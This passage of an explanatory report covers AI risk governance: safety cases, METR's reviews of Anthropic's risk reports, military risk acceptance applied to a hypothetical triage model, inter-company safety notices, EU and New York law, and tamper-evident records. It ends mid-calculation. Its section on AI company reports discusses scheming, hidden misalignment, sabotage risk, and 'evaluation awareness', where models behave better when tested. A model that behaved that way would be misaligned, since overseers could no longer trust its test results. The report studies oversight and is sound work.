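Haddon-Cave made 84 recommendations. In a statement that December, he welcomed the government's acceptance of 80 of them, including an independent military airworthiness authority, a new structure of "duty holders" with personal responsibility for safety, and a new approach to safety cases (Haddon-Cave, 2009, *Nimrod Review*). Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’* describes that approach. Safety cases would be renamed "Risk Cases", which does not presuppose that the system is safe. They would be succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and "document-lite". "Home-grown" means that the people who run the system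 write the case, not outside consultants. For the triage model, that would mean a few pages written by Lin with the help of a nurse who works nights.

### Do safety cases encourage confirmation bias?

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks part of the problem is the safety case method itself. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), Leveson argued that engineers who have to show that a system is safe will fall into confirmation bias, looking for evidence that it is safe and explaining away the rest. Leveson recommended that they try to show how the system could be unsafe, and noted that there was little evidence that safety cases prevent accidents.

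Lin's first draft has this weakness. The developer's test and the hospital's procedure are both real and favourable, and Lin had no reason to look for a night-time problem.

Supporters of safety cases have responded by making doubts a compulsory part of them. In *eliminative argumentation*, which John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein developed at Carnegie Mellon University, the writers list reasons why each claim might be wrong and then try to eliminate them. The reasons come in three kinds:

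- A *rebutting* defeater is a reason to think the claim is false. Patel's 4% rebuts claim 1.
- An *undermining* defeater is a reason to distrust the evidence. If the developer had tested an older version of the model, that would undermine its 0.8%.
- An *undercutting* defeater is a reason why the claim could be false even though the evidence is sound. The hospital's procedure is genuine, but nurses may not follow it at night.

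The method expresses confidence as the number of doubts eliminated out of the number listed. If Lin lists three doubts and eliminates two, the result is two out of three. This does not mean the model has a 67% chance of being safe, because the remaining doubt could be the only one that matters. Lin could also raise the score by adding trivial doubts and eliminating them.

*Assurance 2.0*, from the safety researchers Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, is stricter. Writers must search for defeaters, and the case should not pass while anyone knows of a doubt that could change the decision. Writers record any smaller doubts that remain and explain why they consider them tolerable. Answered defeaters stay in the file so that reviewers can check the answers.

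These methods deal with much of Leveson's criticism, but writers can still leave out doubts they don't know how to answer. The Nimrod case also shows that a list is not enough. BAE had recorded that H73 was open, but nothing in the process stopped the ministry from signing anyway. The triage company would need a rule that nobody signs while any defeater on the list is unanswered, and someone outside Lin's team who can add to the list.

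### Risk reports at AI companies

In 2024, researchers proposed several templates for AI safety cases. Joshua Clymer and colleagues suggested that a developer might argue that its model cannot cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would stop it, or that it is trustworthy even though it could do harm. They also considered relying on the judgement of other, trusted AI systems. Mikita Balesni, one of the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in 2026, led another proposal on how to argue that a model is not secretly scheming against its developer.

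Anthropic then tried something similar on models it had already released. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, which covers its models as of summer 2025, concluded that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that the models, acting on their own, would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. Anthropic published the report with an internal review and one by METR.

Anthropic's later reports look more like safety cases. The section of its *Risk Report* (2026), dated August, on misalignment (models pursuing aims that their developers did not intend) sets out eight numbered claims. Claim 1 is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Claim 3, that severe hidden misalignment across many situations is very unlikely, rests on four smaller claims, including one about Anthropic's tests of the models' behaviour. The *Risk Report* then lists limitations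 and includes a review of the assessment by Claude, Anthropic's own model, which is an interesting experiment but not independent.

A critic who rejects claim 3 can identify which of the four supporting claims is weak, which is harder to do with a general assurance that a company takes safety seriously. However, *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* notes that the sections on automated research and on chemical and biological weapons are less formal. The whole report is 186 pages long, which is probably not succinct by Haddon-Cave's standard.

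The August report also gives an example of a claim failing unnoticed. Anthropic uses filters to block requests for help with biological weapons. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a setting meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging for outside contractors, so the usual reviewers could not have seen the problem. Anthropic later had a model check the affected chats, and it flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, 757 of them from Anthropic's own teams.

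Anthropic deserves credit for publishing this. It also shows why a safety case shouldn't claim that "the filters block such requests" based only on a test of the filters. Even if the test is excellent, the filters may still be off for some users, which is the same undercutting defeater as in the example of the nurses at night.

In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR also made its own assessment of the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR states at the start that, apart from removals noted in the report, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions.

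### METR's disagreements with Anthropic

METR's *Updates* page lists five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026. METR has generally accepted Anthropic's overall conclusions while criticizing the reasoning behind them.

For the first review, Anthropic gave METR both redacted and unredacted drafts of the pilot report. METR asked for more evidence and received some of it in writing and some orally. Both documents then went through several revisions, according to METR (2025). This probably improved the report, but it makes the disagreement harder to see, because when an objection leads to a correction before publication, the published text may show neither the objection nor the mistake.

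In March 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its Claude Opus 4.6 model. Anthropic had given METR one version on 11 February and a revised one on 3 March. METR (2026) published a separate review of each and recommended that readers use the first review, which covers the 11 February version.

The main disagreement was about whether Anthropic's tests were sensitive enough to detect misalignment. METR thought the results might be weaker than they looked because of "evaluation awareness", meaning that a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave better than usual. METR also pointed to some minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed, and suspected there was more. In the terms above, these are undermining defeaters, because they cast doubt on the evidence rather than the main claim. METR still agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low.

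METR added that it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. This is reasonable evidence about frequent problems but very weak evidence about rare ones. A model that caused a disaster once every ten years on average would have a more than 99% chance of getting through its first four weeks without one. The Nimrod's 30 years of flying were much stronger evidence, and they still misled people.

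Anthropic responded by revising its report, and METR expected it to publish substantially that version. The August report also lists among its limitations that "Evaluation awareness may be more prevalent than we believe". Anthropic may or may not have included this because of METR's criticism, but the doubt is now in its own document, so later reviewers can ask what the company has done about it.

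In May METR (2026) reviewed a February report in which Anthropic argued that there was little risk of catastrophe from its models automating AI research. METR did not think the report adequately supported this conclusion, but accepted it because of later evidence. METR again published an original and an updated review. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) lists some of the material METR saw: five passages missing from the public version of the report, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

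### The October 2026 arrangement

Until that autumn, Anthropic could have stopped METR from publishing. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state that Anthropic had the right to veto their review or redact any part of it. Anthropic did neither. They made minor edits after showing the company the review, but changed none of their conclusions.

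A company's power to veto the publication of reviews makes the published ones less informative, even if the company never uses it. Readers see only the reviews the company allowed and cannot tell whether it suppressed others. Reviewers may also soften a criticism to keep the company from blocking the whole review.

The new terms came with much greater access. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was getting "employee-like access" and that METR would publish its results. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto what the team's six members publish. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), they work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, and Anthropic can still require them to remove some sensitive findings.

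The terms of METR's November reviews let Anthropic redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted material. This is an improvement on NASA's Starliner report, where Boeing helped decide on the redactions, because readers of METR's reviews at least have METR's word on whether the missing material matters.

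METR is also more independent than most paid consultants. It accepts no money from AI companies and no donations from employees of frontier AI companies, although the companies give it free use of their models. It depends on them for access, and a company that disliked a review could decline to invite METR back. QinetiQ's formal independence did little good because it had not read the reports. METR clearly does read them, as its long lists of questions suggest.

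### A dispute over a factor of two

The first reviews under the new terms appeared on 5 November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of 15 July had been low. But METR disagreed with Anthropic about its early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, writing that "we think it is plausible that they had crossed" it by then.

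The disagreement seems to be about whether AI had doubled the speed of Anthropic's research. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares the public and private versions of the August report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

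METR's argument is stronger. Anthropic had a reason for leaning below 2, and its public sentence may well have been true. But 1.97 is so close to 2 that the sentence hid the most important fact, much as reporting a miss rate of "0.2% of patients" would hide that 4% of emergencies were missed. The uncertainty was also much larger than the gap between 1.97 and 2, so the measurements could not distinguish them. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives METR's estimate for more recent progress as about twice the earlier rate, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3. Anthropic could have published its private sentence about plausibly exceeding 2, which would have revealed very little to competitors.

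Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further than the official review. Mowshowitz quotes Cotra as concluding from METR's findings and Anthropic's policy that the models have already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration". METR's own position is only that the July models had plausibly crossed the early warning threshold.

Outsiders will find it hard to judge who is right because much of the evidence is missing. METR published a longer study of the same question that day, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could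 not discuss, and warned that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

Anthropic's reason is serious, because the review is about the danger of AI research going too fast, and publishing ways to speed it up would increase that danger. But the redactions also greatly limit outside review. In September, *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argued that outside scientists should be able to read an evaluator's evidence and form their own view rather than trust the evaluator's judgement on difficult questions. Openness would also let them catch an evaluator who was careless or too friendly. In November they mostly had to trust METR, which wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

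Some of the redacted evidence could go to readers who are not competitors. Mowshowitz supports a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic for it. A government safety institute or a second evaluator could also read it in confidence and publish a short statement on whether METR's conclusions follow from it. Most scientists would still not see the evidence, but the public would no longer be relying on one organisation's reading of it.

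The reviews also came late. METR published its view of the threshold nearly four months after the date it covered, when Anthropic's staff had long since moved on to newer models. By contrast, Patel's objection reached the triage company a week before the launch, when Osei could still delay it. If Anthropic wants METR's disagreements to affect its decisions as well as the historical record, METR needs to see the draft safety argument before the decision, and someone at Anthropic needs to answer any disagreements in writing before the company goes ahead.

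## Signed risk acceptances and notices between companies

If Osei launches the triage model despite Patel's objection, Osei is accepting a risk, even if nobody records it. The US military has a detailed procedure for recording such decisions. The Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), usually known as MIL-STD-882E, covers hazards in everything from explosives to software. It requires someone with the right authority to accept a known risk before the system exposes people, equipment or the environment to it. GlobalSpec's *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023) lists the September 2023 amendment as the current version.

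### Severity, probability and the matrix

Staff first grade how bad an accident could be. An accident is Catastrophic if it could kill someone, cause permanent total disability or irreversible and significant environmental damage, or cost at least $10 million. Critical includes permanent partial disability and injuries that may put three or more people in hospital. Marginal includes an injury that makes someone miss a day of work, and Negligible covers anything milder.

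They then grade how likely the accident is, from Frequent down to Improbable. A sixth level, Eliminated, is for hazards that no longer exist. No amount of training, warnings or protective equipment can move a hazard to that level. The two grades together give the risk level. The probabilities below come from the standard's appendix.

| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
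|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent (0.1 or more) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable (0.01 to under 0.1) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional (0.001 to under 0.01) | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote (0.000001 to under 0.001) | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable (under 0.000001) | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

Programs must use the matrix unless their service formally approves its own version, but the appendix is only guidance. According to 2005 conference slides from NDIA, a US defence industry association, the appendix's probability figures were "Done by committee (like a camel)". There weren't enough levels to give each factor of ten its own, so the committee made the "Remote" level cover a thousandfold range, from one in a thousand to one in a million.

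Under the department's policy, the risk level determines who must sign. A program manager can accept Medium and Low risks. A Serious risk goes to the program executive officer, who oversees a group of programs, and a High risk goes to the official in charge of acquisition for the whole service.

These titles change. In November 2025 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, announced that portfolio acquisition executives would replace program executive officers (PEOs) (Lopez, *Acquisition reform means a focus on Warfighter success*, 2026). The Air Force made the switch on 4 July 2026 (AFACPO, *Transition from Program Executive Officers (PEOs) to Portfolio Acquisition Executives (PAEs)*, 2026). An acceptance signed only "PEO" will puzzle a reader in ten years, so the form should include the person's name as well as the title.

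A *user representative* also speaks for the people who will face the danger. When a system enters service, this is the command or agency that formally represents its users. In a test, it is the command or agency responsible for the people exposed. The user representative must formally concur before anyone accepts a Serious or High risk, and must be of equivalent rank to the person accepting it, so an executive can't bypass the users by asking a junior officer to agree.

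A test can need its own risk acceptance, separate from the one for full use. NDIA's *MIL-STD-882E* (2012), a slide deck on the standard, treats tests, fielding and the period after fielding as separate cases. If OpenAI and Microsoft had followed such a rule in 2022, nobody could have argued that a small trial of Bing in India was too early to need approval.

### The triage model on the matrix

Suppose the triage company adopts this system. One patient in 20 is an emergency, so a model that misses 1% of emergencies has a 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005 chance of missing an emergency each time it sorts a patient. At Patel's 4%, the chance is 0.05 × 0.04 = 0.002.

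A missed emergency could kill the patient, so the severity is Catastrophic. If the company measures probability per patient, a probability of 0.0005 is Remote, which makes the risk Serious, and 0.002 is Occasional, which makes the risk High. The boundary is 0.001, which corresponds to a miss rate of 2%.

If Osei, the chief medical officer, may accept Serious risks but only Grant, the chief executive, may accept High ones, Osei could have approved the launch at the agreed 1% but not at 4%. The hospital, as user representative, would have to concur in either case. Its medical director could do so at 1%, but only its chief executive could at 4%.

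Patel's result is clear enough to rate the model High rather than Serious. A model with a true miss rate of 2% would miss 20 or more of 500 emergencies only about 0.3% of the time. The developer's earlier test, with 4 misses in 500, is weaker evidence for Serious, since a model with that 2% rate would miss 4 or fewer about 3% of the time.

But the result also depends on what the company counts. The appendix allows various units of exposure, such as flight hours, miles driven or years of service. A hospital with 10,000 patients a year sees about 27 a day. Even at a 1% miss rate, the chance of a missed emergency on a given day is about 0.014, a probability classed as Probable, so the risk is High. The company could also argue that only one missed emergency in ten leads to death or permanent total disability. The chance of a catastrophic outcome per patient would then be 0.0002 at a 4% miss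 rate, and the risk would be Serious again.

All of these calculations are defensible, so someone who wants to avoid asking for Grant's signature can probably find one that doesn't require it. The standard requires programs to document their numerical definitions of probability, and the triage company should do this before it sees any test results. According to slides from the U.S. Air Force (2014), Air Force policy let programs add numbers suited to their own system but did not let them change the severity categories. One Air Force test complex is stricter about software. In its software matrix, a risk that is Serious under the standard counts as High (U.S. Air Force, *DAFI91-202_AFMCSUP_AEDCSUP*, 2026).

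The risk level also depends on how many of the model's misses the nurses catch. In the earlier example, they caught 90% by day and none at night, leaving 7.4 missed emergencies among 10,000 patients, or 0.00074 per patient. That makes the risk Serious, so Osei could sign. If the nurses caught less than about 71% by day, the risk would be High.

The standard gives good reasons not to depend too heavily on the nurses. It ranks safeguards by effectiveness, from removing the hazard by design down to procedures, training and protective equipment. For Catastrophic and Critical hazards, it advises against relying on that last group alone. It also requires programs to verify that a safeguard is in place and works. Nobody at the triage company has measured how many misses the nurses catch, so the risk should stay High until somebody does.

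### What the form should contain

A usable risk acceptance fits on one page. For the triage model, it might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| System version | February version, as tested on 3 March |
| Use | Sorting arriving patients at one hospital, day and night, from 10 March |
| Residual risk | Misses 20 of 500 emergencies (4%), or 0.002 per patient: Catastrophic, Occasional, High. Effect of nurses' checks not measured |
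| Objections seen | Patel's objection of 3 March, attached in full. Patel maintains it |
| Conditions | Developer consents in writing to exceeding the 1% limit. A nurse checks every patient, including at night. Lin reports every known miss to the hospital within 24 hours |
| Expiry | 10 April, or the next change to the model or its settings, if sooner |
| Signatory | Grant, chief executive, under the company's risk policy. The hospital's chief executive concurs |

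The version matters because after an update, Grant's signature would cover a model that is no longer running. MIL-STD-882E similarly requires the program to give the government the system configuration and documents supporting each acceptance, and the government keeps them for the life of the system.

The "objections seen" field prevents the most common excuse, that nobody told the signer. Lin should attach Patel's own words, because a summary by the person who wants the launch may leave out the doubt about nights. Patel should also see the finished form but not sign it, because a later reader could mistake the signature for approval.

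Each condition needs someone responsible for it. Otherwise, everyone may assume that someone else has checked whether a nurse is on duty at 3 a.m. The form should also state what happens if a condition fails. The simplest rule is that the acceptance ends and the hospital goes back to sorting patients without the model.

The V-22 Osprey, a military aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like a plane, shows why a risk acceptance should have an expiry date. *Osprey Aircraft* (Moldafsky, 2026), testimony to Congress from its audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), reports that the program had 28 unresolved assessments of Osprey-specific risks as of June 2025. Their median age was about nine years, and 17 had been unresolved for six to 14 years. The Air Current reports that the program had classified a dozen Osprey risks as both catastrophic and remote, including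 one from impurities in the gear steel. The triage model would get the same classification at a 1% miss rate.

The program had also accepted six general risks, such as bird strikes, for its whole life. That seems reasonable because the danger from birds doesn't change much from year to year. Lifetime acceptance would be a poor rule for an AI product whose model, settings and users can all change within a month.

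A Navy review of the Osprey recommended that every year staff review and revalidate risks and brief users on the open ones, according to Southern Maryland Chronicle's *NAVAIR Affirms Osprey Safety* (2025). When a risk acceptance expires, someone has to decide again whether to accept the risk, and a person who has to sign for the ninth year in a row may ask why nobody has paid for the repair. Expiry dates would not have fixed the aircraft, since GAO found that difficult engineering and changing funding priorities had caused some of the delays.

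### What a signature proves

Grant's signature is good evidence that Grant approved this text and took responsibility for the decision. The signature and the company's risk policy together show that Grant had the authority to do so. The signature does not show that the 4% is correct, that Grant understood it, or that launching was reasonable. It also doesn't bind the patients, who have not agreed to anything. The two companies can agree on which of them will pay if a patient wins a lawsuit, but that agreement does not take away the patient's right to sue.

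A genuine signature by an authorised person can still mislead. Joe Kilminster's signature on Thiokol's fax did not show that Allan McDonald had refused to sign it. The person signing may also not have read the form, especially an executive who signs 40 acceptances in an hour and so has an average of 90 seconds for each.

To make rubber-stamping harder, the company could ask Grant to write one or two sentences answering the objection. "I accept this because nurses check every patient, and I have asked the hospital to confirm that this happens at night" would show that Grant had read Patel's doubt, whereas "Approved" would not. The company should also keep the forms that Grant refused or sent back. If Grant has signed 200 forms and refused none, a reader will trust the next signature less, although staff may have withdrawn the bad requests before they reached Grant.

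Other records can help show how much attention a risk acceptance received. Under the U.S. Air Force's *AFI91-202_AFMCSUP_AFLCMCSUP*, the chair of a program's safety group signs the minutes of its meetings, and the program files them in its official records. An investigator can check these minutes to see whether anyone discussed the risk before the acceptance was signed. The same rules also provide a central system for tracking High and Serious risks.

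An employee who signs without authority may still bind the company. Suppose Lin emails the developer, "We accept the 4%." Inside the triage company, this isn't a risk acceptance, because Lin has no power to accept a High risk. But in American and English law, a company may be bound by what an employee agrees to if the company itself led the other side to reasonably believe that the employee had authority. Lawyers call this *apparent authority*. If the triage company has let Lin handle every negotiation with the developer, the developer could argue that it was entitled to rely on Lin's email.

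The companies can avoid this argument by exchanging lists of who may accept which risks and updating them when people change jobs. Someone could still replace the attached test report after Grant signs, so the form also needs to be sealed.

### Sending a notice to the other company

A signed risk acceptance in one organisation's files doesn't protect people in another organisation who never see it. In November 2023 an Osprey crashed off Japan, killing all eight people aboard. According to Moldafsky, the accident investigation found that the program office had not shared the results of earlier risk assessments of the aircraft's gearbox. This limited each military service's chances to change its guidance and training.

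To prevent such gaps, MIL-STD-882E requires a hazard tracking system that both the contractor and the government can access. It records each hazard, the safeguards, the evidence that they work and every risk acceptance. Two AI companies could keep a similar shared register, but they would need to limit access, since the developer will not want a customer to see other customers' problems.

Without a register, the companies have to rely on notices. The minutes of 6 March gave Lin the task of telling the developer about Patel's objection. A good notice might read:

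> We sent this safety notice to Novak (safety lead) and Reyes (deputy) at 9:00 on 6 March, with a copy to the safety mailbox. The February version of your model missed 20 of 500 emergencies (4%) in our test of 3 March, above the 1% limit we agreed on. We have attached the full test report. Our chief executive will decide on 9 March whether to launch on the 10th. Please confirm receipt by 9:00 on 7 March. By 9:00 on 8 March, please tell us whether you dispute this miss rate and what you will do about it.

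The contract should settle what happens next:

1. The developer names two recipients and a mailbox, in case one person is away.
2. One of them acknowledges receipt within 24 hours. If no acknowledgement comes, Lin telephones, then sends a message recording the call.
3. The developer replies in substance within 48 hours. It can accept the figure, dispute it or ask for the test data, but "we are looking into it" does not count as a reply.
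4. If the deadline passes, Lin sends the notice to both chief executives.
5. If there is still no answer by the end of 9 March, the triage company postpones the launch.

The last rule matters most because each company will otherwise interpret silence in its own favour. The developer may think the triage company has dropped the matter, while the triage company may take the lack of protest as consent to the launch. At the Macondo well, BP never answered Halliburton's question about the centralizers, but the work went on.

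The companies also need to agree on what calls for a notice. If every odd answer from the model does, the developer will soon stop reading the notices. *New AI Incident Reporting Framework Proposed for DOD* describes a 2026 proposal with a useful definition. The proposal would give US Defense Department staff and contractors a way to report certain AI incidents. These include cases in which a system goes beyond its approved limits, starts to perform markedly worse, or does harm that nobody intended, as well as cases in which it "could foreseeably" do such harm. The words "could foreseeably" would cover Patel's test, in which no patient came to harm.

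Published AI contracts offer less than this. Anthropic's standard commercial terms in 2025 required notices to be in writing, and notices took effect only when received. Customers could email them to an address used for all legal notices. The terms set no deadline for answering a safety concern. Large customers often negotiate their own contracts, which may be better, but these are rarely public.

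The EU has published model clauses for public bodies that buy AI. If a supplier has reason to think that a high-risk system does not meet the clauses, it must correct the system immediately and inform the buyer, even if the buyer has not raised the problem. A private company could copy this requirement into its own contracts and add names and deadlines.

### The right to suspend service

Anthropic's 2025 terms also let it suspend a customer's access in several situations, including when it reasonably believes that the customer is breaking its usage rules or that its services are at risk. It promises to make reasonable efforts to give written notice. A developer needs some power to suspend access because it may learn of a dangerous fault before its customers do.

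But a sudden suspension can be dangerous too. If the developer cuts off the triage model at 2 a.m., patients could wait in a queue that nobody is sorting. The contract should therefore require the hospital to keep a manual procedure ready. It should also require the developer to phone the nurse in charge before switching the model off, unless leaving it on would be even more dangerous. The hospital should be able to stop using the model at any time, without asking anyone or paying a penalty.

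The notice of suspension should state the reason, the affected version and what would allow service to resume. The dispute between Anthropic and Palantir makes it easy to imagine two companies disagreeing over whether a suspension was a safety measure or pressure in a commercial quarrel. An investigator could check a reason written at the time against the test results, although it would not prove good faith.

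### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act classifies systems for triaging emergency patients as high-risk and requires the companies behind them to share information with each other. The Act uses different terms from those used here so far. Because the triage company sells a finished system under its own name, the Act would probably treat it as the system's "provider" and the hospital as the "deployer".

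If the model is general-purpose, meaning it can do many different tasks, its developer must give the triage company documentation of the model's capabilities and limitations. A supplier of components for a high-risk system must also have a written agreement with the provider that sets out the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. Some free and open-source components are exempt, but general-purpose models are not.

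The triage company must give the hospital instructions that cover the system's accuracy and known risks. If the company later finds that the system does not comply with the Act, it must correct, withdraw or disable the system and, where applicable, inform the hospital.

The hospital, in turn, must tell the triage company and the authorities without undue delay if it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger health or safety, and it must suspend use. After a serious incident, it must inform the triage company immediately. When the triage company learns that its system presents such a risk, it must investigate the causes, together with the hospital if the hospital reported the risk.

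The Act does not appear to require the triage company to forward the hospital's report to the model's developer, or the developer to respond. The two companies can close this gap by adding both duties to their written agreement.

The Act requires the provider to judge that the remaining risk is acceptable, but it doesn't require a named person to sign that acceptance. A named person does have to sign the declaration of conformity, which states that the system meets the Act's requirements. This assurance can be accurate without showing that Patel objected or that Grant decided to go ahead.

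Many of these duties do not apply yet. The rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The high-risk rules were due in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to apply them from 2 December 2027 to uses such as triage, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A triage model might fall into either category, so the company should settle early which one applies.

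### The Code of Practice for general-purpose models

The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers of general-purpose models a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft have signed it. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

Developers that sign the transparency chapter promise to keep their model documentation up to date and to retain old versions for ten years after the model goes on the market. A company that builds on the model can ask for further information it needs to understand the model or comply with the law, and the developer should answer within 14 days except in unusual circumstances. That is much too long for Lin, who writes on 6 March about a launch on 10 March. Still, it is one of the few published deadlines for an AI developer to answer a business customer, and it could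 serve as the outer limit in a contract.

The safety and security chapter applies only to the most capable models. The developer must report to the Commission's AI Office why it considers a model's risks acceptable, how it decided to proceed, and what conditions would undermine its reasons. Grant's form includes fields for all three, but a deployer has no general right to read the developer's report.

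### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025 and signed amendments on 27 March 2026. The act covers frontier models, the models that require the most computation, when companies develop, deploy or operate them in New York.

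Companies should be careful with older summaries of the Act. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes requirements for developers to keep documents about safety protocols for five years, undergo a yearly independent audit, and keep the audit report for the life of the model plus five years. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*, the final Act has no audit requirement, though developers must still report safety incidents within 72 hours.

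The amended Act is much closer to California's SB 53. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the two laws' requirements for safety frameworks and transparency reports as identical. Large developers must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. SB 53 requires developers that redact these documents to keep the unredacted information for five years. New York's period is very likely the same, but a developer should check the amended text before deleting anything.

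New York is also preparing to enforce the Act. Large developers must register with the state by 1 January, and Attorney General Letitia James announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

None of this would help the triage company much. It does not train frontier models, and the developer's reports go to the state or the public, so the triage company would have to find any relevant warning in a published document. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the California, New York and Illinois laws together because they all cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. A warning from one company to another about a 4% miss rate is still mostly governed by their contract.

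### How long to keep the records

Retention periods vary widely, even for records about the same system.

| Record | Who keeps it | Minimum period |
|---|---|---|
| Documents supporting a risk acceptance under MIL-STD-882E | US government | Life of the system |
| Technical documentation and declaration of conformity for a high-risk system (EU AI Act) | Provider | Ten years after the system goes on the market |
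| Automatic logs of a high-risk system (EU AI Act) | Provider and deployer, for the logs each controls | Six months, unless other law requires longer |
| Documentation of a general-purpose model, including old versions (Code of Practice) | Developers that signed | Ten years after the model goes on the market |
| Records of serious incidents with the most capable models (Code of Practice) | Developers that signed | Five years |
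| Unredacted information behind published safety documents (RAISE Act) | Developer | Very likely five years |

The six-month minimum for logs is the most likely to cause trouble. If a patient's family complains eight months after a death, Grant's signed form will probably still exist, but the log that shows which version of the model sorted the patient may be gone. The companies could agree to keep the log entries that identify the version, the time and the model's output as long as they keep the form. These entries take up little space, although the hospital would have to make sure keeping them complies with privacy law.

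## Making records hard to alter or backdate

The triage company may keep Grant's signed risk acceptance for ten years, and its own staff could edit the file at any time during that period. Someone could also write an objection after a patient has died and backdate it to 3 March. File timestamps are weak protection because an administrator can usually change those too.

Cryptography can make a record *tamper-evident*, meaning that anyone who checks can detect a later change. It can't prevent the change or restore a deleted file.

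### Hashes, signatures and timestamps

A *hash* is a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a file. SHA-256, a common method, turns a file of any size into a 32-byte hash. If someone changes "4%" to "0.4%" in Patel's objection, the hash changes completely. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same SHA-256 hash, so anyone who kept the hash from 3 March can check within a second whether a file produced in court two years later is the same one.

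Patel needs a *digital signature* to show who wrote the file, because a hash does not show this. The signature uses a private key, which Patel keeps secret, and a public key, which Patel gives to everyone. Patel's computer calculates the signature from the hash and the private key, and anyone with the public key can check it. A valid signature shows that somebody with Patel's private key signed exactly this text. If the IT department can also use the private key, the company could sign in Patel's name, so Patel should keep the key on a device that it cannot be copied from.

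Patel's own computer supplies the date on the signature, and Patel could set its clock back. A *trusted timestamp* gets the date from a third party. *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)* (Adams, Cain and colleagues, 2001), better known as RFC 3161, describes the usual method. Patel's computer sends the hash to a timestamp authority, which adds the time and a serial number, signs the result and sends it back as a token. The authority never sees the objection, and the token does not identify the person who asked for it.

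The token proves that the file existed by a certain time, but not that it was new then, since anyone can get a token today for a document from 2024. Nobody can backdate a token without the authority's private key, but anyone who stole that key could issue tokens with any date. Adams and colleagues suggest getting tokens from two authorities, so that a forger would have to steal both keys.

### From a chain to a tree

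A company that seals many records can link them in a *hash chain*, in which each entry contains the hash of the one before. If someone alters entry 6, it no longer matches the hash in entry 7. Correcting the hash in entry 7 changes that entry too, so it no longer matches the hash in entry 8, and so on to the end. But a company that holds the whole chain can recalculate it in moments, so the chain is useful only if an outsider has kept a recent hash. The chain is also cumbersome as evidence, because to show that the first of a million records is unchanged, the company would have to hand over about a million hashes, or 32 megabytes.

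A *Merkle tree* needs far less. The log's software hashes each record, combines the hashes in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash is left. This hash, the *root*, depends on every record.

A toy version can be worked by hand. Suppose each fingerprint has two digits, and the rule for combining a pair is to triple the left number, add the right one and keep the last two digits. The log has eight records. Patel's objection is the sixth, and its fingerprint is 54.

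| Level | Fingerprints |
|---|---|
| Records 1 to 8 | 17, 42, 08, 63, 29, 54, 71, 36 |
| Pairs | 93, 87, 41, 49 |
| Groups of four | 66, 72 |
| Root | 70 |

The first pair gives 3 × 17 + 42 = 93, for example. To prove that Patel's objection is in the log, the log's operator supplies three fingerprints: 29 for record 5, 49 for records 7 and 8, and 66 for records 1 to 4. Anyone who has the objection and the root can then calculate:

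- 3 × 29 + 54 = 141, which leaves 41.
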